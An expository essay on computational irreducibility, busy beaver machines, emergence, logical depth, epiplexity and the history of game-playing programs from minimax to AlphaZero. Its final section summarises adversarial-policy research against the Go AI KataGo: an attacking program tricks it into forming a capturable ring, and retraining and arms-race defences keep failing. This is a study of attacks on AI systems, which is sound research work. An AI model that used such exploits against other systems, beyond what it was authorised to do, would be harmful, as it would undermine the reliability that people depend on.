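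There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration listed them in a way that left 181,385,789 to examine, and proved for each one whether it halts. Programs called deciders, which can settle the question for large families of machines, handled all but thirteen. Some deciders look for loops. Many others find a set of tape patterns that a machine can never leave and that doesn't include a halting position. The remaining thirteen machines needed their own proofs. The proof assistant Coq, software that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, checked the whole argument.

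One of those thirteen machines, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. At a billion steps a second, that would take over 10³⁵ years. No one could have learned that it eventually repeats by running it one step at a time, but people worked it out by reasoning about the rules. So some results that seem impossible to predict from watching a machine run can still be predicted with the right argument.

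With six states the numbers become much larger. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound for S(6) in 1964 was 436. A machine that an anonymous contributor called mxdys found in June 2025 raised it beyond

10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1))

where 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The innermost part is a tower of about eight tens. That gives the height of a second tower, which gives the height of a third. The machine that runs for this long, and then stops, has a table of twelve rules.

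Small machines can also encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 isn't the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, which AI helped to produce, also showed that this machine never halts. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but this can't be proved within the theory. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports smaller examples from February 2026, including a 372-state machine whose halting can be neither proved nor disproved in Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

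### Antihydra

By 30 October 2026, bbchallenge had reduced the undecided six-state machines to 608, not counting equivalent versions. Many of them are hard for a specific reason, and the best-known example is a machine called Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give an exact shortcut for it. At certain moments the machine's tape holds two blocks of 1s, and their lengths, a and b, determine everything that follows:

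- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is more than 0, subtract 1 from a and replace b with 3(b + 1)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, halt.

After its first eleven steps, the machine is at (0, 4). It then goes through (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56), (9, 86), (11, 131) and (10, 198). When b is a million, one of these shortcut moves replaces about 750 billion steps of the Turing machine.

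Even so, nobody knows whether Antihydra halts. It probably doesn't. If each value of b were even or odd at random, like a fair coin toss, a would rise by 2 half the time and fall by 1 half the time, so it would tend to grow. By the standard theory of random walks, once a reached 100, the chance of it ever running out would be about 10⁻²¹. The bbchallenge page classes Antihydra as "probviously" non-halting. But b isn't random, and a proof would have to show that there are never enough odd values to make a run out. A related problem concerns the fractional parts of powers of 3/2, which Wolfram notes have eluded mathematicians for at least half a century.

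Rules like these resemble the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all questions of this general type. The question about Antihydra may still be answerable, because there could be an argument specific to that machine.

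Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published their paper in October 2026 and also used AI to find new shortcuts of this kind. Their system, based on Google's Gemini models, handled each machine in four stages:

1. It ran the machine for five million steps and looked for patterns of repeated blocks on the tape.
2. A language model wrote a short program to predict how the lengths of the blocks would change. The model could test its guess on tapes of its own design, including ones that the machine might never produce. For Antihydra, this is how it would find the halting rule, which may never come up in the machine's actual run.
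3. The model drafted a proof and revised it in response to criticism.
4. A team of AI agents turned the draft into a formal proof in Lean, another proof assistant.

Starting from 1,094 undecided six-state machines, the system found and proved shortcuts for eleven that nobody had analysed before. For some of them, the researchers added a second stage with a newer model. Each of the eleven halts exactly when a particular arithmetic process reaches a stopping condition, and it is still unknown whether any of these processes ever does. The system also produced proofs or new shortcuts for fifteen machines that people had already studied.

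These shortcuts show that being undecided is different from being irreducible. Antihydra is reducible, since its rules let anyone skip ahead by billions of steps, but its final outcome is still unknown. By contrast, a known amount of work is certain to produce the cell in row n of Rule 30, and the only question is whether there is a quicker way.

### Weak emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a form of emergence in terms of this kind of unpredictability. He called a feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the behaviour of the parts but can be derived only by simulating them. Strong emergence would require a feature that the parts and their arrangement don't determine. Weak emergence is therefore compatible with how engineers understand computers.

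A strength of the account is that whether a feature is weakly emergent doesn't depend on how quick or well informed the observer is. But this makes the idea hard to apply. Nobody can say for certain that Rule 30's centre column is weakly emergent, because someone may yet find a shortcut for computing it.

*Setting the demons loose* (2022) raises a different objection. Irreducibility rules out only predictions of the highest precision, and most predictions are less precise than that. A forecaster who says it will rain tomorrow afternoon has made a prediction, even without saying where each drop will land. Irreducibility therefore isn't enough to make a weakly emergent feature unpredictable in general.

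### Looking at the system more coarsely

In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed summary of its contents. They then looked for a new rule for the coarse cells such that running the old rule for N steps and then summarising gave exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step. With such a rule, anyone who needs only the summary can run the coarse version and ignore the details.

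Their clearest example is Rule 146, which looks random. A cell becomes black (1) only if it and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111. Suppose the cells are grouped in threes, and each group is treated as one coarse cell that is black only if all three are black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, in which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 is easy to predict, because every finite block of black cells loses one cell at each end per step until it disappears.

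It works because, under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a triple can be black only if three whole triples were black three steps earlier. The small-scale disorder continues, but it never creates a new large black region.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld apply the method to Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. Black cells are cars, and each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. They group the cells in pairs and record only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting coarse rule tracks traffic jams without following any particular car.

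They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. This is only a partial answer to Wolfram, because a coarse version of a rule isn't necessarily simpler. Some coarse versions are just as complicated as the original or need dozens of cell colours. With blocks of six cells, for example, Rule 110 needs 63 colours instead of 64.

Rule 110 also has a very simple coarse version, which marks each block of five cells black only if it reads 01010. That sequence can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so every coarse cell is white after the first step. This prediction about a universal machine is correct but of almost no interest. Rule 146 is a more useful success, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. To show that an irreducible system can have a coarse version that is both predictable and interesting, Israeli and Goldenfeld built a system that runs Rules 110 and 128 side by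 side, then ignored Rule 110 in the coarse version. This proves the point in principle, but the system is rather artificial.

Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that they couldn't coarse-grain. They suspected this was because their computers were too slow, but there might have been a deeper reason. The number of possible summaries grows very quickly with the size of the blocks, and they could check every two-colour summary only for blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to discard large groups of bad summaries at once, which let them search blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but couldn't prove there were no more.

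Coarse prediction works for chaotic systems too. In the logistic map, knowing the starting value to 15 digits is not enough to predict x after 60 steps. But for almost every starting value, x will spend a third of its time below 0.25 and half below 0.5 in the long run. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure in a room without tracking individual molecules.

But a coarse question can still be hard. Whether Antihydra halts is a yes-or-no question, yet the answer may depend on whether each number in its sequence is odd or even. Coarse-graining helps only when the details left out don't affect the answer, and knowing the rule is often not enough to tell whether they do.

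## Where do new structure and skill come from if every step follows a fixed rule?

An unpredictable result may still contain nothing new. The output of a deterministic program depends only on the program and its input, so in a sense they already contain it before the run begins. Samuel wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that someone hasn't put in, and two theorems about information seem to support him.

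### The theorems

Claude Shannon's theory measures information in bits. Finding out which of eight equally likely answers is right, for example, provides three bits. Suppose W is something a person wants to know, X is data about it, and Y is whatever a computer produces from X alone. The data processing inequality is:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. Processing the data can preserve or lose information about W, but can't add any. If a blurred photograph fits eight number plates equally well, no software can work out the right one from the photograph alone.

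A similar theorem holds for Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. If f is any transformation that a computer can carry out, then:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

We can prove this by combining the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a few instructions, of fixed length c, that run the second program on the output of the first. The combined program produces f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than this one. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column therefore have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program to produce them only needs the rule, the starting row and an instruction to stop after a billion cells.

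*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the objection to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. If the random numbers used in training also come from a short program, the weights contain almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, so it is hard to see where the skill came from.

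Both theorems are correct, but neither accounts for computing time. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, so a program that finishes in a second counts the same as one of the same length that takes 10³⁰ years. In Shannon's theory, the answer to a question carries no information if only one answer is possible. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, so if W is the answer to that question, both sides of the data processing inequality are zero, and they would still be zero after somebody worked out the answer. The theorems therefore make the assumption Turing criticised, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

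Multiplication shows how much this leaves out. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly. The product determines the two primes, and a short program could find them by trying every possible divisor, so in both theories the product contains all the information about its factors. But that program would not finish in any practical amount of time, and even the best published methods for ordinary computers are far too slow.

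Trager, Szpankowski and colleagues (2026) extend Shannon's model of communication to senders and receivers who can draw logical conclusions. A sender can then leave out facts that the receiver can infer. According to IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?*, the value of a message then depends partly on what someone can conclude from it.

### Logical depth

Before pocket calculators, people bought printed tables of logarithms. A table contains almost no information beyond the formula for a logarithm, but it saves its owner a lot of calculation. In 1988, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring the work stored in an object by its logical depth, which is the time that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. He explained the idea again in *Complexity in the Universe*.

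Bennett treats the programs that produce an object as competing explanations of it. The shortest program requires the fewest arbitrary assumptions, so its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A program that stores the object and prints it runs much faster, but is often much longer than necessary. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits.

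| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | Shallow: a short program prints them quickly |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Shallow: the shortest program stores them and prints them |
| The second million digits of pi | Very low | Possibly deep: the known short programs are slow, but nobody has proved that a fast one doesn't exist |

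Coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity of the three, so Bennett regards this complexity as a measure of randomness rather than organisation. He also compares a fossil with broken glass. The pieces of glass fit together in enormous detail, but a hammer can produce them in an instant, while a fossil is plausible only as the result of long evolution. An old rock needn't be deep, because a computer might be able to simulate its uneventful history quickly.

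Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he calls the slow growth law. A more accurate version of the objection about new information is therefore that a deterministic process can create depth, but only by running for a long time.

In his 2012 article, Bennett also imagines a history of the Earth in which a fixed program makes every choice that chance made in the real one. The plants and animals in that world would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as real ones. So there may still be much to learn from an object that came from a short program.

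He distinguishes deep objects from "ambitious" ones, which set off a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out. The rules of chess together with a learning program seem ambitious in this sense, and the trained network they produce is probably deep, though nobody has proved it.

Logical depth is hard to use in practice. No program can compute it for every object, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short, slow program that nobody has found. According to *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, an object's depth can also change enormously with a small change in how close to the shortest length a program must be to count. Depth measures past work, which may not have produced anything useful.

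### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit T, and give each one a total cost in bits:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program. The other term is the average number of extra bits needed to record the actual data X, given the program's predictions. An outcome to which the program gave a probability of 1/8 costs three bits, and one it predicted with certainty costs none. Call the program with the lowest total cost P*. Then:

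- Epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P*. It measures the structure that the learner can find.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the average number of extra bits when using P*. It measures what still looks random.

A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

With these definitions, Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic process can add information. A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

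However, everything the generator adds is noise, with almost no epiplexity. The paper's theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows, under a similar assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a very slow rate. The evidence that simple rules can produce a lot of learnable structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

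Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much the networks learn. A network reads data in pieces called tokens. Before it sees each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the number of bits needed to record the token that comes next, using those probabilities. The loss falls as the network learns.

The simpler method adds up how far the loss is above its final value at each training token. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Suppose the loss starts at 1 bit per token, falls in a straight line to 0.4 over ten million tokens and then stays there. The area is half of 0.6 times ten million, so the estimate is three million bits. With random data the loss never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

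This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a teacher network on the real data and a student network on examples that the teacher generates. Rebuilding the student requires only a record of which examples it received. At each step, this record grows by roughly as many bits as the gap between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so it stays short as long as the two networks make similar predictions.

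The stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a result several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank data in a similar order. *Requential Coding* (2026) used the stricter method to compress language models to about one bit per weight when the models' size and training data made the best use of the available computing power. So a network's number of weights doesn't directly measure how much it has learned.

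### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on three elementary cellular automata. For each rule, they started with a random row of 64 cells and applied the rule for 1,000 steps to get past the initial disorder. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict from the resulting row the row 48 steps later. Finally, they estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these later rows.

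| Rule | New cell | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Opposite of left | Quickly reaches the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | None | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because it moves the whole pattern one cell to the right at each step and swaps black and white. After 48 steps the swaps have cancelled out, and the row is the original moved 48 places. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, so a network can keep finding regularities that improve its predictions. Its formula is Rule 30's with left and centre exchanged. Rules 30 and 54 are equally simple and their runs are equally long, but only Rule 54 produces much that a transformer can learn.

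These results depend heavily on the kind of learner. A short program could predict the output of all three rules perfectly by running them. With one token per cell, that would take about five billion cell updates for the whole test set, far less arithmetic than the transformers use. The formal definition allows any program within the time limit, so all three rules should have low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy. The experiment instead measures what transformers can find through training when they must predict the final row directly. In another experiment in the paper, transformers learned to predict Rule 30 when it ran for only eight steps.

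### Emergence

Finzi and colleagues use this difference between learners to explain emergence. One of their examples is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules produce gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. Someone with enough computing power can predict the grid by running the rules and doesn't need the idea of a glider. Someone with less computing power has to learn which patterns exist, how they move and what happens when they collide. Describing these patterns takes longer than describing the rules, but predicting with them takes less computing.

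Under the paper's formal definition, a system is emergent if two observers with different time limits find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but the difference between the amounts they find over many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. Unlike Bedau's weak emergence, this kind depends on the observers. The paper doesn't prove that the Game of Life meets this definition.

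The paper reports an experiment that fits the idea, in which transformers had to predict Rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly. Others worked through 16 stages of four steps each, writing down every intermediate row. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook the direct models, and epiplexity fell sharply. The likely explanation is that the step-by-step models had found the short solution of running the rule, while the direct models had to keep learning more about the moving patterns. The paper infers this from how well the models performed and how much information they had absorbed.

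The same reasoning helps explain AlphaZero's skill. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would take impossibly long. AlphaZero's network can judge a position in a fraction of a second, but it needs millions of weights to do so. The information in those weights came from computation during training. That information is useful only to a player who can't examine every continuation, which includes every person and every computer ever built.

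### Learning more than the source contains

Finzi and colleagues tested the claim that a network trained to imitate data can never learn anything that wasn't used to produce the data. They used a program that generates a sequence of 512 symbols from a set of eight. The program draws each next symbol using a table that gives the probabilities of what follows each symbol. The network saw the sequence and a copy of the table with some entries missing.

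To predict well, the network had to use the probabilities it was given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The generating program never estimates anything, because it has the whole table. The network's final loss matched the theoretical best for combining these two strategies, so it had apparently learned a method that the generating program doesn't use.

The paper compares this to a detective story. An author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to name the murderer before the last chapter has to reason from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore require skills that nobody used in writing it. But the experiment involves a much simpler skill than solving murders, and it doesn't show how far a network trained on human writing can surpass the people who wrote it.

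### Limits of the measure

Epiplexity depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulated financial crisis. A model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell, which makes prices fall further. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply.

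It is also difficult to use as a training target. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that to improve its score directly, a network would need a signal that takes little compute to obtain for each small batch of data, and neither estimation method naturally gives one.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful either. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same information in Shannon's and Kolmogorov's sense, but the position-first format had higher epiplexity, probably because it is harder to work out the moves from the position than the position from the moves. After further training, networks that had learned from the position-first format were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

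### What comes from outside

A machine can also get its complexity from its surroundings. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path would look complicated if you drew it, but the ant is only heading roughly towards home and going around obstacles as it meets them. In Simon's view, the complexity is in the surface of the beach, and a machine of the ant's size with a few rules for slopes and obstacles might behave in much the same way.

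He then proposes that people are also quite simple, and that their behaviour looks complex mostly because their environment is. To support this, he counts a person's memories as part of the environment. That makes the claim much easier to defend but also weaker, because most of what distinguishes a chess master from a beginner is then outside the person. Similarly, we can call a language model simple only if we count its weights as part of its environment.

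Simon's explanation doesn't cover every case. Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, so its complexity can't come from a complicated environment. A complicated result can come from a long run, a complicated environment or both.

Training data are the main outside source of structure and skill for language models. Finzi and colleagues estimated that ordinary web text has more epiplexity than chess games or small images, given the same computing power. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was also only a tiny fraction of the information in the text.

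Feedback from a score can bring in information too, but usually not much at a time. A game of chess has three possible results, so learning the result provides at most about 1.6 bits. When a program plays against itself, even that information doesn't come from outside, because the rules and the moves determine who won. By contrast, the result of a laboratory test of a new drug depends on facts about the body that the program may not have had, so it can provide information that the program couldn't have obtained by further computing.

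The steps and the input do nothing without each other, so it makes little sense to credit each with a percentage of a skill. But it is possible to change one and keep the other fixed. Samuel's checkers program had the same learning rules and list of features before and after its practice games, so its improvement came from running those rules. A language model takes the same kinds of steps before and after training, but it produces gibberish with its initial random weights, so its skill depends on how training changed the weights.

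The data processing inequality still limits what a program can learn about the world. A program that only plays chess against itself can learn from the rules alone how to beat the world champion, but it will never find out who the champion is, however long it runs.

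## How do simple search procedures outplay the people who wrote them?

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and nobody can write down the best move for every position. But a programmer who isn't good at chess can still write a search procedure, which tries many moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score.

### A small game tree

Samuel's checkers program searched by minimax. For example, suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. A formula scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for the player.

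| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Row B contains the highest score, 9, but the opponent picks the reply and would pick the one worth 2. Move A guarantees at least 3, so minimax chooses A. In a deeper tree, the program does the same at every level, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on the player's.

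The program can reach this answer without scoring all nine positions. After scoring row A, it has a guaranteed 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program can skip the rest of that row. The first reply to C scores 1, so it can also skip the rest of C. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, scores five positions here instead of nine, and it always finds a move as good as the one minimax would choose.

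The saving is much larger in deeper trees. If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d moves ahead, minimax scores bᵈ positions. When d is even, alpha-beta may need to score only 2b^(d/2) − 1. For chess, with 35 moves per position and four moves by each side, that reduces about 2.25 trillion positions to about 3 million. But alpha-beta achieves the full saving only if it looks at the best moves first. A program that read the table above from the bottom row up, and each row from right to left, would have to score all nine positions.

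Even perfect pruning can't solve chess. Chess has more than 10¹²⁰ possible games of 40 moves by each side, and pruning would still leave more than 10⁶⁰ to search. A program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead, unless it can work backwards from the end of the game.

### Working backwards from checkmate

When only a few pieces are left, a program can work out perfect play. With a king and queen against a lone king, there are fewer than 37,200 different arrangements of the pieces, once mirror images and rotations count as the same. The program finds White's wins like this:

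1. It lists every legal arrangement twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every position in which Black is already checkmated.
3. It marks every position in which White can move to a marked position.
4. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. The positions left over are draws.

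If the program also records the round in which it marked each position, it has the length of every win. For endings with more pieces, it does the same for Black's wins and looks up the result of any capture in a smaller table it has already finished. These tables are called endgame tablebases.

The program needs the rules of chess but no advice about strategy. It is short, but it has to run for a long time. Lichess's *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes how Bojun Guo spent five months in 2018 generating the tables for seven pieces, using two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once. They cover about 424 trillion positions.

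The longest wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. The figures below count the moves until the winning side gives checkmate, makes a capture or promotes a pawn.

| Pieces on the board | Longest known forced win |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves |
| 6 | 243 moves |
| 7 | 517 moves |
| 8 | 584 moves |

The longest win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, counted to checkmate. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, found a 584-move win after working through the eight-piece endings without pawns, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). The record had roughly doubled with each extra piece, and *Eight-piece tablebases* notes that people had expected about a thousand moves for eight pieces. The eight-piece tables are still incomplete, so someone may yet find a longer win.

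Human experts can't explain most of these moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands an earlier set of long wins no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. Tablebases also corrected theorists' belief, held since 1851, that a knight could draw against two bishops by reaching a particular defensive set-up. The bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves.

ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which one player had a forced checkmate in 370 moves. A strong chess program found the one move that kept the win after a minute, but rated the position only slightly better for that side. A win this long may not be achievable in an ordinary game, because either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

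Chess tablebases show that programmers can know every rule a program follows and still be unable to foresee its moves. The program contains no secret knowledge of chess, but its moves are perfect.

### Deep Blue

A program that plays full games of chess needs a way to estimate who is ahead. IBM's Deep Blue used alpha-beta search on special-purpose chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, winning two games, losing one and drawing three.

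Deep Blue contained a lot of human knowledge. Its engineers built an evaluation with about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and tuned much of it by hand with a grandmaster's help. Grandmasters also prepared its openings. None of the engineers played nearly as well as Kasparov, so the extra strength had to come from the search. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions per move, which would take a person checking one position a second more than 1,100 years.

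Brute force is a fairly accurate description of Deep Blue and an even more accurate one of tablebases. Neither could do anything except play chess. People often object that brute force isn't intelligence, but it was enough to beat the world champion, so simple steps can produce superhuman play whatever we call the ability. The objection is relevant instead to whether success at chess shows that a machine could succeed at tasks where it can't try billions of options, and Go was a harder test of that.

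### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and it is very hard to write a formula that judges who is ahead. Programs with hand-written rules, like those used for chess, reached only a medium amateur level, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Programs that estimated a move's value by sampling possible continuations reached a strong amateur level.

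Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined sampling with neural networks. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another estimated who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally preferred the third or fourth. From what it had learned by imitating people, AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose this move about one time in 10,000. It played the move anyway because it had searched through the positions that could follow and rated the move highly, and it went on to win the game. Search had taken AlphaGo beyond the human play it learned from.

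Lee won the fourth game with a move that surprised AlphaGo's designers just as much. The program had again estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, and its search had not accounted for it.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind then left out the human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search that improve each other.

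For any position, the network puts out a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of:

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is how many simulations have already tried it, N is how many have reached this position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average result of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 60 tries scores about 0.18. Another with an average of 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and 9 tries scores 0.25, so the next simulation follows the second move, even though its average is lower so far. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates the result,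 and the search includes this estimate in the averages of the moves that led there.

AlphaZero learns by repeating a loop:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play.
2. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose both sides' moves.
3. For each position, it records π, the share of simulations that tried each move, and z, the final result of the game.
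4. Training adjusts the weights so that v gets closer to z and the network's probabilities get closer to π.
5. The program plays more games with the improved network.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search spends 60% of its simulations on it, training raises that probability. The search usually plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead. As the network learns to imitate the search, it gives the next search a better starting point. Training also uses the final results of the games, which show which side actually won under the rules.

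After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs in the world. Training was that quick only because 5,000 specialised chips generated the training games. A single chip would have needed more than two years. ChessBase's *The future is here: AlphaZero learns chess* reports that AlphaZero then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest.

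Critics thought the conditions, including a fixed minute for every move, had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind repeated the test in 2018 with 1,000 games, giving each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to The Next Web (2018). In further games described in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero was still ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish started to outscore it only with 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

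AlphaZero managed this while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. This weakens the objection about brute force, because the better player searched about a thousandth as many positions per second. But AlphaZero still searched far more than a person does. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that a grandmaster looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat, and AlphaZero examined that many in less than two thousandths of a second.

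The researchers who built AlphaZero supplied the rules, a way of representing the board, the design of the network and search, and a few settings, such as how much randomness to add for each game. They didn't supply any openings, strategies or values for the pieces. AlphaZero still arrived at much of what people already knew. During training, it often played each of the twelve most common human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games. A human opponent could be confident that AlphaZero would win even if they couldn't predict any of its moves.

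### Losing to moves that wouldn't fool an amateur

The strongest Go programs also have a weakness that nobody planned. KataGo, the best open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, and it could still win when KataGo ran ten million. Yet amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

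Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this:

- **Practice on the attack.** KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The updated program defended well against the original attack, but a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer then trained KataGo on that attack too, and another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move.
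- **An arms race.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations a move.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's type of network, which is best at spotting local patterns, with a transformer. It lost to ring attacks as well.

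The cause may be that these programs practise by playing against themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* argued that ring-shaped groups are rare in such games, so the programs have few chances to learn how to handle them. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play.

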